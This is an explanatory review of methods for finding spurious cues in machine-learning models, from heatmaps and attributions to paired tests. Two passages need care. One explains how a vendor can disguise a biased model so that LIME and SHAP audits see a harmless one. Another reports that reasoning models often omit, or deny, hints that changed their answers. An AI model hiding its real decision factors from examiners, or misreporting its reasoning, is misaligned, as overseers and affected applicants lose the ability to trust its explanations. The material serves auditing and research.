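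The researchers then trained another type of network to redraw negative scans to look positive, and positive scans to look negative. The redrawn scans are counterfactual explanations. The network changed the lungs in ways that match real signs of the disease, but it also altered the borders and often added or removed letters. The original models usually changed their classification when a scan was redrawn.

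Swapping the letters between one positive and one negative scan confirmed the suspicion. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative scan, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These figures come from a single pair of scans, so we can't tell from them how much the letters matter on average.

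Testing on data from elsewhere would not have revealed every irrelevant feature the models relied on. The models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If one of these was correlated with the disease in both places, a model could rely on it and still perform well on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

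The harm was probably small. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis* reports that several hospitals had installed at least one such model, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, searched COVID-19 datasets for particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists put together, the sharpness and contrast of a scan predicted the diagnosis. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have these two shortcuts, although they could contain others that the study didn't look for.

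### Describing a model's cues from its outputs alone

These three early studies examined image or text models that are far behind current ones. Newer work has tried to reduce the access and manual work that such searches need. A heatmap usually requires access to the model's internals, and LIME requires a real case to start from. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that needs neither, only the probabilities that an image classifier returns.

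The search starts with a short description, such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability that the picture belongs to the category under study. One language model suggests how to change the description, based on whether the probability has gone up or down and how much further it must rise. A second language model rewrites the description. The system records the best descriptions and tests their words one at a time. It stops after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the classifier recognises the category in ten consecutive pictures.

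The words that remain describe what the classifier responds to. One standard network often classified pictures of water, waves or sea animals as "snorkel", even when they contained no snorkel. Another classified general scenes of typing as "space bar", whether or not the key was visible.

Carnemolla and colleagues also tried their search on Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. Starting from "a picture of a bird", it produced "water" for water birds and "branch" for land birds. To check that such words identified the real problem, they used them to sort the training pictures and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% that researchers get when they know each picture's background. Unlike the search, the retraining needed data from the owner.

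The method works poorly when a classifier relies on something hard to put into words, such as a texture. It failed on howler monkeys, which usually appear among dense leaves. A round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full search for one category can take over four hours. The researchers tested it on standard research networks, not commercial products.

An auditor without access to a vendor's model could use such a search, and so could an outsider who can see scores. Limiting the number of submissions would slow both down.

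### Starting from the data instead

An owner who has the training data can also look for suspicious features before building a model. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) did this for software that identifies apps or malware from encrypted network traffic. The software can't read the encrypted messages, so it uses details such as addresses, timing and packet sizes.

For each field, their tool BiasSeeker computes the *mutual information* with the correct answer, which measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the answer. It then adjusts the result for chance:

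adjusted score = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the mutual information, E is the mutual information expected by chance, and H is the uncertainty about the field or about the answer, whichever is larger. A score near 0 means no link beyond chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Experts review the highest-scoring fields and decide which ones should not predict the answer.

Across 19 public datasets, network addresses and port numbers were consistently among the most important features. These often reflect where the traffic was recorded. Malware can contact a different address and still be harmful, so an attacker could exploit a model that relies on addresses.

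The researchers then hid the addresses and ports in six datasets and retrained two types of model. Accuracy fell in every case. One neural network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.1% on a set of app traffic and from 39.1% to 28.7% on a set of ransomware. With server names blanked out, the same network became slightly more accurate on three of the six datasets, which contradicts the researchers' claim that hiding server names also consistently lowered accuracy.

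Like an average of attributions, a ranking of this type can place a feature low when it is informative on only a few forms. Because 96% of the lender's forms have an ordinary date, the date has only about a tenth as much mutual information with repayment as debt does. Experts who checked only the top of a long list would miss the date.

The statistics also don't show whether a feature is spurious, because the same field can have the same score in two systems but be a weakness in only one of them. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that a server name may be a sound clue to which app somebody is using but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware authors can change it.

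## When explanations miss the feature or mislead

The snow behind the wolves and the tag on the horse pictures were easy to recognise once an explanation pointed to them. But an explanation can leave out a feature the model relies on. The explanation method may be unable to show it, the company that supplies the explanation may have hidden it, or a language model explaining its own decision may not mention it.

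### Looking for a feature nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted a feature in the training pictures of one category. In one task, a model judged bone age from X-rays of hands, and they put a hospital's tag on every picture from the pre-puberty group. They also tested a striped pattern and a blurred background as planted features, and used knee X-rays and dog breeds for the other tasks.

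To test whether a model relied on the planted feature, they added the feature to pictures that the model had placed in other categories. They classed the model as flawed if it then moved more than 85% of these pictures to the feature's category, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

They tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps made with four methods, a ranking of the training pictures by their influence on a prediction, and *concept activation*, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, such as stripes.

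Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag and the stripes in pictures that contained them, but they were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there. Concept activation also worked for the tag and the stripes, provided the user thought to test for them, but it did not work for the blur.

Heatmaps also gave false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged pictures to normal models, the heatmaps often highlighted the tag even though these models ignored it. The similarity between these heatmaps and one that highlights only the tag was between 0.41 and 0.81, where 1 means identical.

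An owner who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps that flawed and normal models produced for such pictures, and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to the flaw. Their numbers support this less clearly than the paper suggests. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But the difference would alert an owner only if the owner could tell what it meant.

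Their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, is better evidence on this point. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
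|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept activation made people more doubtful, lowering the model's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an owner who gave that rating might still deploy the model.

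In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained software to judge from a single explanation whether the model behind it was flawed. On pictures of simple shapes, the software was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heatmaps and 80% to 89% when given influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the picture did not contain the planted feature.

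However, the software learned from the explanations of 70 flawed and 70 normal models, and the researchers had planted the same feature in all the flawed ones. An owner can't build such a training set for a feature that nobody suspects.

Explanations alone may not reveal this failure. The first sign may come from elsewhere, such as the drop in accuracy that the COVID-19 models showed on scans from a new source. Once the owner suspects a feature, Adebayo and colleagues advise producing heatmaps for pictures that contain it. The owner can also add the feature to ordinary pictures and see whether the decisions change, which is how the researchers established which models were flawed. This test requires only the ability to submit pictures and see decisions.

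### Why a zero attribution proves little

Attributions can also mislead an owner who already suspects the right feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods that are *complete* and *linear*. With a complete method, the shares assigned to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. With a linear method, if the score is one function of income plus another function of debt, the share for income depends only on the first function. Shapley values have both properties.

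Suppose an owner uses the attribution to judge whether small changes to a feature would change the score. *Sensitivity* is the chance of noticing when the score does respond, and *specificity* is the chance of giving the all-clear when it does not. The theorem states that for any way of reading the attribution, the worst-case values satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which is already the best this limit allows.

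The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and that some of the cases used for the average lie outside that range. It also assumes a type of model flexible enough to behave in any way near the case and follow simple straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but the lender's four-term formula does not.

An example with one feature shows why the limit exists. Suppose a score depends only on the hour a form arrives, forms arrive evenly around the clock, and one form arrives at noon. The hour's attribution for that form is then the score at noon minus the average score.

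| Model | Score at noon | Average score | Attribution | Effect of waiting two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 for each hour after noon and subtracts 0.5 for each hour before | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Subtracts 2.0 outside 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but waiting helps the applicant only with the second. The third has a large attribution, yet waiting two hours changes nothing. The attribution depends on the scores at all hours, while the applicant cares about the scores near noon. A flexible model can combine any scores near noon with any average across all hours.

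This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost all the tests, Shapley values were about as accurate as guessing at identifying which features affected the output and indicating whether to raise or lower them. LIME and methods based on the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. The main tests changed features by up to a tenth of their range, so they don't show how well Shapley values predict the effect of a large change, such as a different file format.

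The researchers also proved that a simpler approach works, which is to change the feature and run the model again. With *n* random changes to one feature, the chance of noticing a response is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest response that matters, δ is the size of the range tested, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance. Testing ten features that may act together takes about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. An owner can afford this for a few suspected features but not for every pixel of an image.

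When features are correlated, explanations can also change each time the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example of a model trained 20 times from different random starting points. Shapley values rank income first in about half of the versions and the ratio of debt to income first in the other half. The paper proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. An owner can detect the problem by retraining the model several times and comparing the rankings. Combining the results gives a stable ranking if the owner accepts ties between correlated features. But an outsider faces only the version in use, so the owner still has to test that one.

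Attributions can also include features that have no statistical link to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports this for LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. A model may use such a feature to correct another one. For example, the number of days since payday might not predict repayment, but a model could use it to adjust a bank balance that is always higher just after payday.

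An explanation that highlights payday misleads someone who wants to learn what predicts repayment, but it helps an owner looking for weaknesses, because the model does use that feature. An applicant could change the score by entering a different payday. Searching the training data for fields that predict the outcome on their own would miss this weakness.

### A model that behaves well only under examination

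The explanations discussed so far came from people who wanted them to be right, but a vendor that knows its model uses race or gender may want them to be wrong. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how such a vendor could hide a feature from both methods.

LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial variants of a real case, and these variants often look unrealistic. Changing the fields of a loan form at random might produce a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. The vendor can train a detector to recognise such inputs and then combine two models:

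e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real applicants get the biased decisions, while the explanation mostly describes the harmless model.

Slack and colleagues tried this on three public datasets. In each, the biased model used only race or gender, and the harmless one used a single unrelated or acceptable feature. The table shows how often the disguise removed the hidden feature from first place in the explanation.

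| Data | Hidden feature | LIME | SHAP | Real decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

With the disguise against LIME, the combined model made the same decisions as the biased one on every real case in the test. The disguise against SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of real decisions, because the detector misclassified some real cases as artificial. It was also less effective when the harmless model used two features, removing race from first place in the explanations for only 67% of the defendants.

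The trick would fail on the invented lender's form if the explanation software filled in values from other real forms. The form's income, debt and date fields are independent, so any mixture of real values looks like a real form. A paired test that changes one field to another believable value should also get past the detector, because the altered form still looks real.

An examiner who sees only decisions can also look for the disguise itself. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rely on the fact that similar cases normally get the same decision. For each input they find the most similar real cases and compute

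score = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the typical distance to similar cases with the same decision and d₂ is the typical distance to those with a different one. If similar approved forms are 0.2 away and similar refused forms are 0.6 away, an approval scores 0.75 and a refusal scores 0.25. A disguised model gets many low scores on artificial inputs, because a different rule decides them. The method therefore measures how far scores fall between real and artificial inputs.

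Carmichael and Scheirer tested it on the same three datasets, with five disguised models and three undisguised ones for each explanation method. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 separated the two groups. For LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. They could find this narrow range because they knew which models were disguised, but an examiner would have to set the threshold without knowing this. They also removed suspicious artificial inputs and generated new ones, which brought the hidden feature back into the explanations.

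Their method needs a collection of realistic cases and many submissions, which they advise sending slowly so that the vendor doesn't become suspicious. They did not test it on a vendor that uses the disguise only occasionally. Access to the full program would allow a more direct check, because the program must contain the detector and the second model. Both papers used models that researchers had built for the purpose, and neither reports a vendor that hid a feature in this way.

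### Explanations that an applicant can't check

An applicant with one decision and one explanation can check much less than an examiner can. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the applicant to someone a nightclub bouncer turns away because of their skin colour while giving a different reason, such as their shoes.

A company can automate misleading explanations. It makes the real decision with the hidden feature, then invents a rule that uses only acceptable features and gives the same decision for this applicant, and sends that rule as the explanation. The applicant can confirm that the details in the explanation are correct and fit the decision, but can't find out whether the same rule applies to anyone else. There are many suitable rules, because half of all possible yes-or-no rules agree with any one decision.

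Two applicants can discover the lie by comparing their applications and the lender's decisions. If the lender says it refused one applicant because of debt but approved another with the same income and debt, something else must have affected the decision.

To estimate how long it might take to find such a pair, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data and replaced applicants' values for four sensitive features with those of other applicants. Changing all four altered 4.25% of decisions, and changing only sex and personal status altered 0.27%. They calculated that 99% confidence of finding a pair would require 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. Based on their percentages, 99% confidence requires about 110 to 1,700 pairs.

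Few applicants could submit that many forms, and the company could block anyone who tried. A feature with a larger effect takes fewer forms to detect. A month-end date changes the lender's decision for 51% of applicants, so seven randomly chosen pairs would be enough to detect the effect with 99% confidence, but only if somebody thinks to test the date.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a company can mislead people without inventing a rule, by picking a convenient explanation from the many that are defensible. For each person in the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of the same model's decision. The company also controls the explanation method, its settings, the type of model and the reference cases used for comparison.

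The choice of reference cases alone could hide the lender's flaw. A month-end date has an attribution of +1.92 when compared with all past forms, but 0 when compared only with other month-end forms, because its value equals their average. Both calculations are correct, and the lender could defend the second as comparing applicants with others who applied at the same time of the month.

A plausible explanation isn't good evidence that the model works. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random answers.

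Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful when both sides want the same thing, as when a developer looks for faults in a model. But when a bank explains a refusal to someone who may challenge it, the two sides have opposing interests. An examiner would need to run the system just to check that the bank's explanations relate to its decisions. The researchers conclude that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

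This is convincing when the examiner already has a feature in mind. It is less clear how direct tests alone would uncover a feature nobody suspects, and Bordt and colleagues call for more research on what an examiner can establish from queries. But they object to explanations that the bank designs. An examiner can produce new ones, choosing the method and reference cases, and use them to decide what to test.

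### The reasons a language model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning, called *chain of thought*, before they answer. An employer might take this text as an explanation of why a screener preferred one résumé. To test whether such text is reliable, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

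*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023) is an early demonstration of misleading explanations. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text that suggested an answer significantly shifted the models' outputs, but their reasoning did not mention it. Those models are now outdated.

Newer *reasoning models* write a long thinking text before a separate answer for the user. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, for some types of hint, the models revealed the hint's influence in as few as 25% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that some reasoning models wrote that they had not seen a hint that had demonstrably affected their answer.

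Other results were mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without a thinking stage, but the study used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. Another study found that reasoning was also often unfaithful in natural settings, without planted hints.

Young (2026) extended Anthropic's test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using six types of hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion paper, reports that 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed an acknowledgement in at least 58.9% of cases.

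These percentages come from a keyword search, which can't distinguish an explanation that cites a hint as a reason for the answer from one that mentions the hint but dismisses it. The search could also miss a hint that the model paraphrased. The rates may differ for a model screening real résumés, or for the stronger models released since.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short explanation leaves something out, and a hint might work by leading the model to a good argument, which it then states. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as an account of the argument, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know whether a sentence of praise can change a ranking, because the sentence can do so even if the reasoning never mentions it.

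When this failure occurs, the employer sees a sensible reason. The screener ranks a résumé first and cites the candidate's experience, when the sentence of praise decided the ranking. The employer can test for this by running the résumé several times with and without the sentence and comparing the rankings, which only requires being able to submit résumés. If the thinking text is available, the employer can also read it for features to test, but a feature it doesn't mention may still have affected the ranking.

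Someone who controls the model can also test whether the reasoning affects the answer. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut or corrupted, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

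## Testing whether an irrelevant detail changes decisions

The hypothetical lender can read its model's scores, so a single paired test is enough to confirm a suspicion. Testing other systems takes many pairs, because a language model's answers vary from run to run and a feature may matter in only a few percent of cases.

### The procedure

1. List the features that might matter. Suspicions can come from explanations, from the columns of the training data, from staff who know how cases arrive, and from the list of things applicants can change cheaply.
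2. For each feature, take a sample of real cases and make two versions of each case that differ only in that feature.
3. Check the pairs. Somebody other than the person or program that wrote the edits should confirm that the feature changed and that nothing else did.
4. Run both versions and count the pairs in which the decision flips, separately for each direction.
5. Work out whether chance could explain the difference between the two counts, using a stricter threshold the more features there are on the list.
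6. Repeat the test on fresh cases for the features that passed.

The owner should choose the list, the number of pairs and the threshold before seeing any results, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result passes the threshold will eventually confirm almost any suspicion.

### Counting the flips

Suppose a lender that uses a language model tests 100 features on 1,000 applications each. One of the features is formal wording, and the 1,000 pairs come out like this:

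| | Casual version approved | Casual version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 440 | 60 |
| Formal version refused | 25 | 475 |

In 915 pairs the decision stayed the same, so those pairs don't favour either version. *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 85. If wording had no effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 85 tosses the average number of heads is 42.5, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so 60 is 3.8 standard deviations above the average. The usual formula gives the square of that number:

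(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 14.4

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.015% of the time (p ≈ 0.00015). The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Formal wording raises the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, from 46.5% to 50.0%.

Pairing greatly lowers the p-value here. If the lender had given the formal wording to 1,000 applicants and the casual wording to 1,000 different ones, the same two approval rates would give p ≈ 0.12, because differences between the applicants could easily account for the gap.

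The threshold for the p-value also has to account for the other 99 features. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of 100 harmless features would be flagged by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of features, giving 0.0005 here, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Formal wording meets this stricter threshold, but a feature with 60 flips one way and 30 the other would not, because its p-value is 0.0016.

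The strict threshold can miss real effects. If formal wording does cause flips at these rates, a test with 1,000 pairs will detect the effect only about six times in ten. The repeat on fresh cases can use a looser threshold because it covers only the features that passed the first round. If one feature passed and the threshold is 0.05, another 1,000 pairs would confirm an effect of this size about 97% of the time. The repeat also gives a less biased estimate of the effect's size, since features that pass a strict test tend to have first results inflated by chance.

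If sixty decisions flipped in each direction, McNemar's test would give a score of zero, but the feature could still affect decisions. The test detects only a net advantage for one version, and some features, like the file format in Crystal's personality software, help some applicants and hurt others. To detect such a feature, the owner can run unchanged cases twice and compare how often decisions flip with and without the edit. If decisions flip in 2% of identical pairs and 12% of edited pairs, the edit affects decisions even if the flips balance out.

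### A search across seven language models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated most of this procedure. They tested seven language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. Each model wrote out its reasoning, then decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 invented applications) and admit students (1,500 invented applications). The researchers looked for features that changed decisions without appearing in the reasoning as a justification.

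To find candidate features, the researchers sorted the applications for each task into ten groups by similarity and took three from each group. Another language model read each task's 30 applications, but not the decisions, and proposed features that might sway a biased person. It proposed 647 features across the three tasks, of which 91 were duplicates. A language model then wrote the paired versions for each feature, and a different one judged whether the edits had changed anything else. This check eliminated 235 of the remaining 556 candidates (42%), leaving 321.

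Testing began with about 200 pairs per feature, and the number doubled at each stage. The researchers used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. Because checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive, they required much stronger evidence early on than at the end. They stopped testing a feature once its chance of ever passing fell below 1%. They also dropped any feature that appeared as a justification in a model's reasoning in more than 30% of ordinary decisions, or in more than 30% of the responses for pairs where the decision flipped. Early stopping saved about a third of the computing.

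In the end, 52 combinations of feature, model and task passed. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. These are some of the larger ones:

| Task | Feature | Model | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 |
| Admissions | White-sounding name | Gemma 3 12B | −5.8 |
| Hiring | Male rather than female | Claude Sonnet 4 | −5.1 |
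| Loans | Error-free English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |
| Hiring | Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B | +4.0 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence of this. The language effects matter most to an owner worried about exploitation, because applicants can use a chatbot to correct their English and make it more formal in seconds, whereas they would have to lie about their ethnicity.

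The evidence for these effects is stronger than the published margins of error suggest. Claude Sonnet 4's 6.0-point effect comes from 1,490 pairs, and its p-value implies that roughly 120 decisions flipped one way and 30 the other. The published 95% interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points uses a formula that treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants. Accounting for the pairing narrows the interval to about 4.4 to 7.6 points. The unpaired formula probably also explains why a third of the 52 intervals include zero, even though every effect passed a much stricter test.

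The range of 1.5 to 6.0 points also leaves out the largest effects. In one test, adding statements about online courses and a willingness to learn raised acceptance by 18 points. In a hiring test, error-free English raised it by 21.5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded both because they appeared in the models' stated reasons. That makes sense in a study of hidden influences, but an owner looking for weaknesses should include such features in the search, since applicants can exploit a preference whether or not it is stated.

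### How much the search would miss

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by planting biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans according to a particular feature, using 20 features, each in both directions. In 40 cases they told the model to hide the bias, and in 40 to state it. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. In the six it missed, the paired test had found a significant effect, but the program that checked the model's reasoning wrongly classified the feature as cited.

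So the paired test detected every planted bias. But these biases were easy to detect because the instructions told the model to *always* approve or reject based on the feature, which should produce far larger effects than natural biases do. The planted features also came from the list the method had already generated. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how often the method would find a subtle effect or generate a new feature.

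Repeated searches also gave different results. In five runs on the same loan data with Gemma 3 12B, the method found an effect of gender every time, effects of English and tone four times, and an effect of ethnicity twice. The direction of each effect was the same in every run that found it.

A feature that fails such a test may still affect decisions. The researchers calculated that their usual sample of 1,000 to 2,000 pairs could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points. In a separate check, they rewrote the edits for nine hiring features three times and ran them on Gemma 3 12B. The four features that had passed the main test for at least one model changed acceptance by 1.6 points on average, compared with 2.0 points for the five that had not passed. An owner who reports that a feature had no significant effect should also report how large an effect the test could have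 missed.

### Why a correlation in the data isn't enough

A model doesn't necessarily use every feature that predicts the outcome in its training data. It may rely on another feature that carries the same information, or it may have learned the meaning behind a word instead of the word itself. Searching the data for predictive features would take less work than testing the model, but some of the features found this way might not be weaknesses.

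Ravuru and Srivastava (August 2026) compared the two directly in *UNMASK*. They used BERT and RoBERTa, older language models from 2018 and 2019, because earlier research had established some of the shortcuts they take. The models read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", although such a word shouldn't decide the answer.

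GPT-4o read batches of sentence pairs without seeing the correct answers and proposed 625 patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate patterns, leaving 172. They tested whether each one was linked to the correct answers in 70% of 5,000 sampled examples, retested the successful ones on the other 30%, and kept the ten that scored best. For all ten, in examples where the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer more often than when the pattern was absent.

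This still doesn't prove that the pattern is responsible, since sentences with negations may differ from others in other ways. To test this, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The line of code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model answered each rewritten example without seeing the original answer. Edits that failed went back for another attempt. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer.

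Instead of counting flips, the researchers measured how far the model's probability for the suspected answer fell after the edit, which can reveal changes too small to flip a decision. They counted a pattern as used if the average fall was over 3 percentage points and p was below 0.01. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts in three separate training runs. Four of the patterns illustrate the range:

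| Pattern | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over two words in common | 3.49 | 15.0 | used | used |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 7.9 | used | used |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 8.05 | 10.1 | used | not confirmed |
| "Always" or "every" first, then "never" or "no" | 10.01 | 7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

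The pattern with the strongest correlation in the data failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the models don't use it, but the test was too small to support that, so it remains unknown whether they do. It had only 27 pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns they confirmed. A test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of that size at their threshold only about 15% of the time, and they would have needed about 120 pairs to reach 80%. The evidence is better that RoBERTa ignores another pattern that BERT uses, because 78 pairs showed almost no change.

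The fall for each pattern is also an upper limit on its effect. When a sentence contained several of the patterns, the edit removed them all at once, so the others may have caused part of the fall.

The researchers ran a contrasting test on film reviews, where words such as "stupid" and "excellent" strongly predict whether a review is negative or positive. Thirteen such patterns appeared often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by the researchers' standard. Removing the words while keeping the opinion changed its probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers had expected this because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. A model that recognises praise doesn't need any particular word for it. This result comes from one model and one training run.

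### Using confirmed features to repair a model

Because each pattern was a line of code, Ravuru and Srivastava could run it on the whole training set and group the examples by whether they contained the pattern and by their correct answer. They then tried several ways of retraining the models with these groups.

For the sentence pairs, the best method trained the main model alongside a simple one that was given only the patterns, so the main model gained little from learning them itself. The method also gave more weight to examples with rare combinations of pattern and answer. On HANS, a test set in which words shared by the two sentences often suggest the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 1.2 points.

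BERT still misclassified many of the misleading examples in HANS. Its accuracy on the three types of example rose from 10% to 55%, from 5% to 35% and from 1% to 19%. In a separate measurement, other retraining methods reduced BERT's response to the confirmed patterns by about 60%.

A different method, retraining only the model's last layer on groups of equal size, worked best for detecting toxic comments. The ten patterns in this task included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. Removing a pattern, together with any others in the same comment, lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on the identity group and type of comment where it did worst from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Earlier work using the same retraining method on hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%. BERT's average accuracy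 fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

It's less clear whether confirming the patterns first improved the repair. A stricter test, which removed one pattern at a time, ruled out one of the ten on BERT. Retraining with the other nine gave 71.8%, compared with 70.7% for all ten, but results with the nine varied by about 1.9 points between training runs. The stronger reason for testing first is to avoid useless work. Retraining the film-review model to ignore patterns it hadn't been using barely changed its accuracy on ordinary reviews, and its accuracy on other types of text mostly stayed the same or fell.

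### Edits that change more than one thing

A paired test can give a clear, repeatable result about the wrong feature. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues completed each of 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills identical. Five older language models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

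The models estimated higher salaries for men, but the difference could have come from gender or from the way each version described the candidate. A man might be a "technical lead" where a woman was a "people manager". To separate the effects of gender and wording, the researchers took 300 résumés and four of the models, and added versions that combined a male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and the reverse. The table gives the change in estimated salary from the female to the male form.

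| Role and model | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| Recruiter: DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Recruiter: Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Recruiter: Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |
| Expert: GPT-4o-mini | −0.2% (not significant) | +1.5% | +1.3% |
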